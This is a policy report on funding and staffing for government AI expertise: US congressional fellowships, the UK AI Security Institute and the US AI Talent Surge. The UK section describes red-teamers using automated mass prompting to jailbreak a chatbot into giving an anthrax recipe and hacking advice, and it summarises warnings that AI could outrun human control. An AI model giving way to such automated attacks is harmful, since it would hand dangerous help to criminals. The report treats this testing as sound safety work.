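Politico also reported that month on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The House Science Committee then wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was to carry out much of the order's testing work. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023)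 reports that the committee was worried about the influence of research from groups like RAND.

In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. He demanded a list of all RAND employees, fellows and consultants who had worked with or for the federal government, and records of RAND's meetings with federal employees (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*).

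### Export controls and Horizon's Republican hosts

The next major report came from the right, in the Washington Examiner. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* appeared after Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellow's time there, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

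The newspaper found more direct evidence in two profiles on Horizon's website. One fellow supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, so both fellows worked on a policy that some people in Horizon's donor network wanted. Both received offers to stay in government.

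But national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons. A senator who already distrusts Nvidia's business in China may choose a fellow who can help him act on that view. The Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests Horizon is not working for either party. The count doesn't show whether the fellows pushed those offices toward stricter AI policy, since export controls have supporters in both parties.

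A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic claims about AI or opposing burdensome regulation. These essays are better evidence than the unnamed source's account because anyone can read them.

The Examiner also quotes Stretton as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That charge fits the AAAS group better than Horizon, because Nvidia, which has the most to lose from export controls, helped pay for the AAAS fellows. Good Ventures is a private foundation. Open Philanthropy did commit $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but the policy at issue in the article would restrict an AI company's sales.

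### The attacks on effective altruism in 2026

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some of its members and donors prioritise the risks of advanced AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Giving What We Can members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity.

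By September 2026 several senior Trump administration officials had attacked effective altruism by name. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology dangerous. In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about the risks of AI, and President Trump was rejecting calls for an international slowdown. Nolan and Forlini explain that the administration feared losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

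The officials quoted in the article attacked a philosophy and its influence on AI companies, and did not mention congressional fellowships. But Horizon would find it hard to deny a connection to the movement. Its largest named donor has long funded effective altruist groups, and Giving What We Can's American arm gave Horizon $104,741 in 2024. A Republican office that was comfortable with a Horizon fellow in 2025 may now worry about how the placement looks, whatever the fellow believes. The movement's politics add to the problem, since 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum leaned left.

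In 2023 critics said that worry about future catastrophes distracted Congress from regulating AI companies, but in 2026 the administration treated the same worry as a threat to American AI. Both groups could be right that donors have influence, but they disagree about whom that influence helps.

### How strong is the case against the donors?

The critics claim that a funder with policy aims pays people who work in government, that those people move policy in the direction the funder wants, and that voters cannot see it happening.

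The claim about aims and payment is largely true of Open Philanthropy. It listed the 2022 fellowship under its work on the risks of advanced AI, and it had recruited the first class to build a community around its longtermist interests. Horizon later became independent, which puts some distance between donor and fellow. Horizon refuses money meant to secure "specific policy outcomes," but a donor who wants Congress to take AI risk more seriously could still give, because paying for more people who know about AI risk may be enough to achieve that.

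Horizon responds that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology and that it lets the host choose the fellow and direct the daily work. The host's control is a real safeguard, because a senator can turn down an applicant or ignore a fellow's advice. But the host chooses from people whom Horizon has already selected and trained. An office that sought a fellow because it had no technical staff may also struggle to notice when the fellow's advice is slanted.

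The evidence that fellows changed policy is much weaker. It shows that they worked on AI in important offices, and in a few cases that their work matched what people in the donor's network wanted. To show influence, a critic would need to know what the office would have done with a different adviser. Drafts, internal emails or testimony from colleagues might reveal that, and comparing the office's positions before and after a fellow arrived would help. Without such evidence, the coincidence in the Banks case is a reason to ask about influence but doesn't show it.

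RAND is the best-documented case of influence. The Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the next week. But RAND is an institution, and it was supplying research and drafting help to the White House. The case shows that Open Philanthropy's grantees could affect policy, but it is weak evidence of what a single fellow could do in a senator's office.

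The claim about secrecy has become stronger, even though Horizon has more donors than it did in 2022. In 2022, anyone could look up the grant, the fellows and their hosts on Open Philanthropy's website. For much of the money since then, public records identify a donor-advised fund but not the donors behind it. Horizon's tax returns don't name donors either, and they arrive late. Its managing director signed the 2022 return in September 2023, more than a year after the first fellows started work.

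### What the rules miss

Congress's ethics rules deal mainly with sponsors that could profit, such as the drug company in the House Ethics Committee's example. A nonprofit like Horizon makes no money when a chip bill passes, so a fellow could spend a year on the donor's favourite issue without breaking the House rule against duties that benefit a sponsor.

Disclosure rules have a similar gap. The reports that senators must file on outside-paid workers name the payer, so a report might list the AAAS but not donors behind it such as Microsoft or OpenAI. The Project On Government Oversight proposes a similar rule for the House, but that rule would also leave a sponsor's donors hidden unless the House required the sponsor to name them.

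Programmes can go further voluntarily. The AAAS said that corporations were among the sponsors of its AI group, according to Knowledgespeak, a publishing industry news service. Horizon reported in its 2022 tax return that it had a conflict-of-interest policy and applied one when selecting fellows. It also reported a board of three voting members, only one of them independent. Such a board is common in a new charity, but it is a weak check on an organisation trying to prove that it is independent of its founders' professional circle.

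Supporters of the fellowships argue that the alternative is worse, because briefings paid for by companies fill the gap when congressional staff lack technical knowledge. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million. Horizon spent $5.2 million in total in 2024. The sums are not strictly comparable, since company lobbying covers many subjects and fellows have daily access that lobbyists lack. But they do show that without the fellows, Congress would still get plenty of outside advice, much of it from companies with a direct stake in the rules.

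This is a good argument for having technical staff in Congress, but a weaker one for letting private donors pay them. Officials in Congress told Politico that they relied on AAAS fellows because they lacked money and people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for "brain power" it could "just hire". Zwetsloot largely agrees, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs this expertise on its permanent staff.

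## Staffing the UK AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

The British government hired AI researchers directly instead of relying on fellows paid by outside donors. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its researchers test AI models, look for ways to make them safer, and brief ministers. They have no legal power over the companies whose models they test.

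### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, that the pace of development surprised even them. That year the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

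Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic, and after he joined he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Politico was already writing about Silicon Valley's influence over British AI plans. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by spring 2026. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right.

The taskforce recruited well-known people first. According to GovConExec's *Academic, Industry Experts Join UK AI Taskforce Advisory Board*, its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge were to lead research on cyberattacks and other risks. By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had also hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,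 and tripled its research team's capacity.

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. In its *Third progress report*, published in February 2024, the institute reported 23 new researchers since October. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers. If all 23 stayed, more than half of the team had been there for less than eight months.

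The team then at least tripled in two years. The New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in spring 2026, but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have counted only researchers.

The institute announced in May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people there. That October, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a post on why he had joined and why other technical people should.

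### The budget

The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million, which would cover about five and a half years at £66 million a year. The annual budget is roughly eight times that of the institute's US counterpart, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including Isambard-AI. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described Isambard-AI as a future contender among Europe's most powerful AI supercomputers. Academic researchers rarely have so much computing power, so it helps the institute hire as well as run experiments. The institute cannot spend the £1.5 billion on salaries, because that figure is the value of the machines.

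UK AISI may receive more money from the autumn 2026 Budget, which provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, the testing of advanced AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement gives no figure for UK AISI's share.

### Who has led it

In autumn 2025 Oliver (Ollie) Ilott, the institute's founding director, became interim director general for AI at its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, had replaced him at the institute. Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he ran an AI research lab and led crisis work during major terrorist incidents.

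Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the government on AI, helped establish the institute and founded the startup Look After My Bills.

The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was promoted from within the institute and had been there from the start, although UKTN presented him as another outsider. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce and had since held leadership posts at the institute, most recently as deputy director of its research unit.

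Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the institute, where she became chief technology officer in spring 2024. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She directed much of the institute's technical work and could now take its findings directly to the Prime Minister. American fellows, by contrast, usually have to persuade a host office before anyone senior hears their advice.

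The arrangement also had drawbacks. Transformer pointed out that the institute was no longer Leung's sole focus. Her work for the Prime Minister went well beyond safety. When she stepped down, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with AI Growth Zones across the UK. Someone who promotes AI investment while running a team that looks for AI's dangers could face awkward choices, although there is no sign that Leung softened any finding.

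She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her resignation left two posts to fill, and the government had not yet chosen her successor as adviser.

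Irving was chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the AI Security Institute's careers page listed him as its former chief scientist. The director, chief technology officer and chief scientist therefore all left their posts within about five months, during a year of unusually fast AI progress. Gal, who had become a research director, had also left that job.

This is a lot of change for a small organisation, but it doesn't show that companies are hiring away its leaders. Beaumont went back to an intelligence agency, Leung kept a part-time role, and the institute does not say why Irving or Gal left. Ilott stayed in government and took charge of the AI Taskforce in August 2026. The taskforce is in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

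Turnover among ordinary researchers is less clear, because the published headcounts are only totals and a team can grow from 30 to 100 while losing many people. Some staff told The New York Times that they saw the work as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they never planned to stay for a whole career.

### Competing with company pay

British civil servants in technical jobs are normally paid under a framework for digital, data and technology staff. UK AISI excludes its research jobs from that framework, saying they need deep expertise in advanced AI. It pays researchers a base salary plus a technical allowance, which they receive as part of their ordinary pay.

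The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert is for a job attacking the safeguards meant to stop AI models from helping criminals. Applications closed on September 30, 2026. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
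| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The institute pays pension contributions of 28.97% on base salary but not on the allowance. A level 7 researcher earns £145,000, nearly half of it allowance, and receives another £21,613 in pension contributions, for a total of £166,613. If the institute paid the same percentage on the full £145,000, the contribution would be £42,007.

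The allowance nearly doubles pay at the top level, but the institute still pays far less than the leading AI companies. According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Even a $2 million package is about ten times the institute's top salary of £145,000 (roughly $195,000). The comparison is imprecise because company packages often include shares, and the gap is probably smaller for junior engineers.

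The institute could afford to raise its maximum pay. Paying 100 researchers the level 7 package would cost about £16.7 million a year before employer taxes, around a quarter of its budget. But paying each of them $2 million would cost about £150 million, more than twice the whole budget, so the institute will still need people who want the job for reasons other than pay.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is one of them. He is a 25-year-old American computer scientist who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute also gives researchers early access to unreleased models and lets them publish and work without "product pressure". Early access is hard to get outside the AI companies and is probably what attracts researchers most.

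### Visas, vetting and interviews

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and can sponsor their visas. Its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or permission to live in the UK indefinitely. The exception for technical staff matters because so many leading AI companies and their employees are in the United States.

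Security vetting limits how useful this is. A counter-terrorism check or the next level up, security clearance, usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and developed vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. The red team strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for the counter-terrorism check, according to its job advert. A researcher who moves from California can start work but may have to wait years to see the most sensitive intelligence. Faster processing would not help, because the wait depends on how long the researcher has lived in the UK.

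Requirements vary by job, and some jobs need no national security vetting. But as the institute works more closely with the intelligence agencies, more projects may be closed to recent arrivals.

The institute has also changed its interviews. Civil service recruiters often want answers in the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result). Outsiders who haven't practised this can do badly even if they would be good at the job. UK AISI follows civil service requirements but doesn't ask for STAR answers, and it tells applicants to prepare to discuss their experience and how they would handle problems in the role.

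The institute seems to have made its selection process more relevant to research, but not much shorter or less demanding. The red team advert lists six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders.

### What the staff have produced

The institute's most reusable product is Inspect, software for testing language models, which it released for free in April 2024. A researcher writes a set of tasks, and Inspect runs them on a model, then records and scores the results. The model can use tools or hold a longer conversation during the tests, and a second model can grade answers too complex for an answer key. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests that anyone can run.

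Inspect may also help the institute hire. The institute lists experience with the software among the skills it looks for, so outside researchers who use it gain a skill relevant to jobs there.

In late 2024 UK AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes a larger exercise with 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Every model proved vulnerable, and the attempts exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each came from one successful attempt, about 3% of attempts worked. Even a rate that low offers little protection against an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

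New York Times reporters watched four members of the institute's red team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. The staff pass such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and then report back.

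In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of how AI abilities were changing, based on two years of evaluations. Narayan said in the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate. Without its own testers, the government would have had to get most of these measurements from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

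Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. UK AISI was the only non-American government body to receive it for safety testing, and published results six days after the announcement. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the institute's staff found the model substantially better at offensive cyber work than any they had tested before.

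One of the institute's tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. But Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute ran its tests under controlled conditions and gave the model explicit instructions and access. A real attacker would have to find a way in, and the company may have people watching for intruders. The institute also found that Mythos did better with more computing power, so the first results might understate what it could do.

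Technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis used the work the same month, when they wrote to businesses telling company boards to treat cyber security as a priority.

By July 2026 the AI Security Institute had also compared these closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A company can block hackers from using its closed model, but on these figures the hackers could download an open model with similar abilities within months.

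Grants let the institute draw on researchers who won't leave a university or move to London. The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million from the institute and its partners. That averages £450,000 per project, or less if some of the money is kept for later rounds. An earlier scheme, which chose 20 recipients in April 2025, offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on the wider effects of AI on society.

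On November 29, 2026, the institute's leaders wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The next day he asked them to publish the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They believed AI abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

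Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, so the institute wasn't his only source. Still, prime ministers rarely repeat their own technical staff's conclusions in public within a day and announce policy alongside them. The episode is better evidence of influence than anything on record for an individual American fellow.

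### Testing by permission

Companies give UK AISI their models voluntarily. In 2024 the government planned an AI bill that would have turned the institute into an arm's-length public body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

Ministers later avoided committing to statutory powers for the institute. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions, Parallel Parliament records. But a regulator that oversees how banks or hospitals use AI can't easily test a new model before it is sold.

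Good staff and a good relationship with a developer evidently don't guarantee the institute access to the developer's next model. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given the institute access that no other foreign government body received. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

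Accounts also differ on how much the institute learns from the companies. The institute says its partnerships give it "privileged access to their development approaches". The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies discuss their general methods and safety decisions but keep training data and technical details secret. Testers who lack those details can observe a model's behaviour but will struggle to explain it.

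The case for a voluntary system is that companies may be franker with researchers who can't fine them. Davies says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". A legal right to test would also be little use without people able to do the testing. But legal powers need not drive those people away, and the powers would help most when a company has something to hide. Burnham's November announcement kept the system voluntary. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluations.

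Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to differences between British and American testing methods. The institute planned to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those standards might reduce the differences. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the staff's work.

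### From safety to security

Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary who renamed the institute, told the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He called the change "the logical next step" in a government announcement reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute would work more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies.

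Critics thought the change left too much out. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a jibe from the technology site The Register that people could now enjoy biased, racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page pointed out that safety covers more than security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The group argued that advanced AI models have cyber weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

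In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, the news service MLex described Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ that autumn as another step "away from safety". Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted the institute to become a lasting authority on AI security and to "resist false certainty" about where the technology was heading.

The staff's later work supports only part of the criticism. None of the seven research areas the institute gave as examples in June 2026 is about bias or discrimination, so the critics were right about that. But the list includes whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control systems that don't, and whether AI can manipulate people. The Alignment Project and the November letter deal with the same problems. The institute emphasises different harms under its new name, but its researchers kept working on loss of control,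 the risk that many of them had joined to study.

### Other ways into British AI policy

Burnikell came up through the ordinary civil service. He started on a summer internship for students from poorer backgrounds, then joined the Fast Stream (the government's graduate scheme). He worked on COVID-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees before moving to AI. Generalists like him know how to get a decision through government, which lab researchers usually have to learn. This route takes years, so it can't fill a sudden shortage of technical knowledge.

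UK AISI can also pass candidates on to other teams. In August 2026 it invited researchers to propose ways of controlling and investigating AI agents more than a year ahead, even if their ideas didn't fit its current plans. Its *Expression of Interest* says recruiters may contact these researchers about jobs at the institute or in a related government team. The pay is the same as in the red team advert.

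Secondments are another route. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make it easier to exchange experts, and the two governments repeated the aim in September 2025. UK AISI also takes people on secondment from other employers, but its job adverts mention secondees only in a note that their benefits may differ. If a company kept paying a researcher it lent to the institute, this would raise the same conflict of interest as the company-funded fellowships in Washington. Publishing the names of the lending employers, and who pays each secondee, would let outsiders check for such conflicts.

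## The US hiring drive and the first AI Safety Institute, 2023 to January 2025

The United States tried to hire AI specialists across the federal government, as well as for a testing institute like Britain's. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, started a hiring drive that officials called the AI Talent Surge. A year later, they counted more than 250 hires. The US AI Safety Institute opened during the same period inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and Congress gave it up to $10 million to start.

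### What the order asked for

The hiring section of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave a White House deputy chief of staff 45 days to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force, with members from OPM, the General Services Administration and other bodies involved in federal hiring. The task force was to speed up and track recruitment, and report to the president within 180 days. The White House science and budget offices also had 45 days to decide which government missions most needed AI staff.

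OPM had the longest list of tasks under the order. Within 60 days it had to review whether agencies needed direct-hire authority for AI jobs and consider letting them make temporary appointments outside the competitive system. It authorized both on December 29, 2023, the last day allowed. Within 90 days it had to organize a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit together and assess applicants on their skills. Within 120 days it had to explain how agencies could use existing pay incentives. OPM also had to look for ways to speed up vetting.

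The Defense Department had to recommend ways around its difficulties in hiring certain noncitizens and giving them access to classified information.

The order provided no new funding. It applied "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies had to pay new recruits from their existing budgets or ask Congress for more.

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully met all of them. Some, such as setting up the task force, were much easier to complete than filling hundreds of technical jobs.

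### Who applied and who got in

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force opened a single website, ai.gov/apply, where people could look for federal AI jobs. Its April 2024 report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, is the fullest account of the results. In the month after the order, according to the report, the government's technology recruitment programmes received almost four times as many AI applications as in earlier periods.

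Presidential Innovation Fellows are senior technologists who spend a year advising an agency. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and then gives them permanent federal jobs. The US Digital Service, based in the president's executive office, hires experienced technologists to improve public services. All three programmes put people on the government payroll, unlike Horizon or TechCongress.

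| Route | AI hires, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned AI hires, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' own hiring | More than 150 | – |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 |
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 |
| Total | More than 172 | At least 72 |

Agencies reported their own figures, and they counted "AI-enabling" staff as well as AI specialists. That category can include lawyers, privacy experts, programme managers and the recruiters who find technical staff. The total therefore overstates the number of machine learning experts hired. The task force left out the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 2,500 people in AI and AI-enabling jobs by the end of fiscal 2024. The other agencies together planned to hire about 500 over the following year.

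The total passed 200 by July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), and 250 by the end of October, according to its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The October figure is only about 80 higher than March's, and the three recruitment programmes had planned 72 hires by August. If they met their targets, agencies hired almost no one else themselves. Alternatively, the later count may have been narrower, because officials described the 250 as "AI practitioners", whereas the March total explicitly included AI-enabling staff.

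Although the order featured direct-hire authority prominently, agencies used it in only about 30% of their announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs. The task force listed six job titles as eligible, adding data scientists and operations researchers to the four in OPM's December memo. The Department of Homeland Security used the authority to recruit for a planned AI Corps of 50 technologists, and had brought in more than 30 by October 2024. They were to work on air travel, border security, cyber defence and combating child sexual exploitation.

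Much of the other work also concerned the government's own use of AI. Recruits wrote policy on how agencies should use AI, advised on federal AI investments and looked at whether AI could speed up permits. The task force listed three priorities (regulating AI, improving public services and supporting research) but did not say how many people it had hired for each. So the number who worked on policy towards AI developers is unknown, but it is probably well below 250.

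### Why more applicants did not mean many more staff

The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. They planned to take 86 AI and AI-enabling fellows in 2024, or about one for every 29 applications. The AAAS had seen similar demand for its six Senate posts that summer.

Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told Axios that he no longer worried about persuading people to choose government over industry. He said many high-quality applicants knew they would earn less and face more bureaucracy (*AI executive order hits 6-month mark*, 2024). Buchanan was promoting the programme, and an application shows only interest. Still, the figures suggest that a shortage of willing people was not the main obstacle.

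Agencies told the AI and Tech Talent Task Force that they needed over 350 more people than they planned to hire. The task force asked Congress to fund AI staff, specialist recruiters and larger fellowship programmes, and to raise the limits on special pay. It also called staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act "underutilized".

New recruits could not always do their jobs properly. The task force surveyed a small sample of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. A specialist hired to audit an AI system can do little without the means to run it. Existing staff were stretched too, because "we didn't take things off their plate," as Buchanan told Axios, and they had to carry out the order on top of their usual work.

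### The institute's first leaders

In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director of the AI Safety Institute and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She added five people to its leadership in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes their duties and backgrounds.

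| Appointee | Job | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety; designs and runs tests of advanced models | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit; earlier at OpenAI |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer; sets strategy | Director of an AI division at the University of Southern California; earlier at two federal research agencies |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer of Commerce's Economic Development Administration |
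| Rob Reich | Senior adviser; works with civil society groups | Political science professor on leave from Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's national AI office; earlier at NIST |

Campbell and Latonero already worked for the federal government, so their moves brought no new people into it. But their experience was useful, because a new office needs people who can get contracts signed and negotiate with other governments. Campbell had helped manage 300 staff and large spending programmes at her previous agency.

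Christiano had by far the most experience of the five with advanced AI models. At OpenAI he led the language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as their developers intend. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. He later started a project to test companies' models independently, which became part of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities.

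None of the five came directly from an AI company. That made it harder to claim that industry was writing its own rules, but it also left the institute heavily dependent on Christiano for knowledge of how leading developers work.

### The money

President Biden's fiscal 2025 budget requested $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department, according to the White House budget chapter *Department of Commerce*. The law firm Akin's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request* reports that this included a $47.7 million increase for NIST. The increase would pay for 44 positions, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024). Some of the increase was for NIST's other tasks under the order, so the institute would have received less.

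Congress had already agreed to a much smaller amount for fiscal 2024, which ended that September. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the figure as "up to $10 million". The $10 million and the $47.7 million belong to different budget years, so the difference between them is not a cut by Congress, but the institute had to recruit its first staff on the smaller sum. NIST's request works out at about $1.1 million per position, including costs other than salary. At that rate $10 million would support about nine people, though the institute could also draw on existing NIST employees.

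The funding had support in both parties. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell had written to the Appropriations Committee in favour of it, and in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) they thanked Congress for including it. Young, Heinrich and Rounds had all hosted fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The three were already leading the Senate's work on AI and had their own reasons to want a testing body, so the fellowships need not explain their support.

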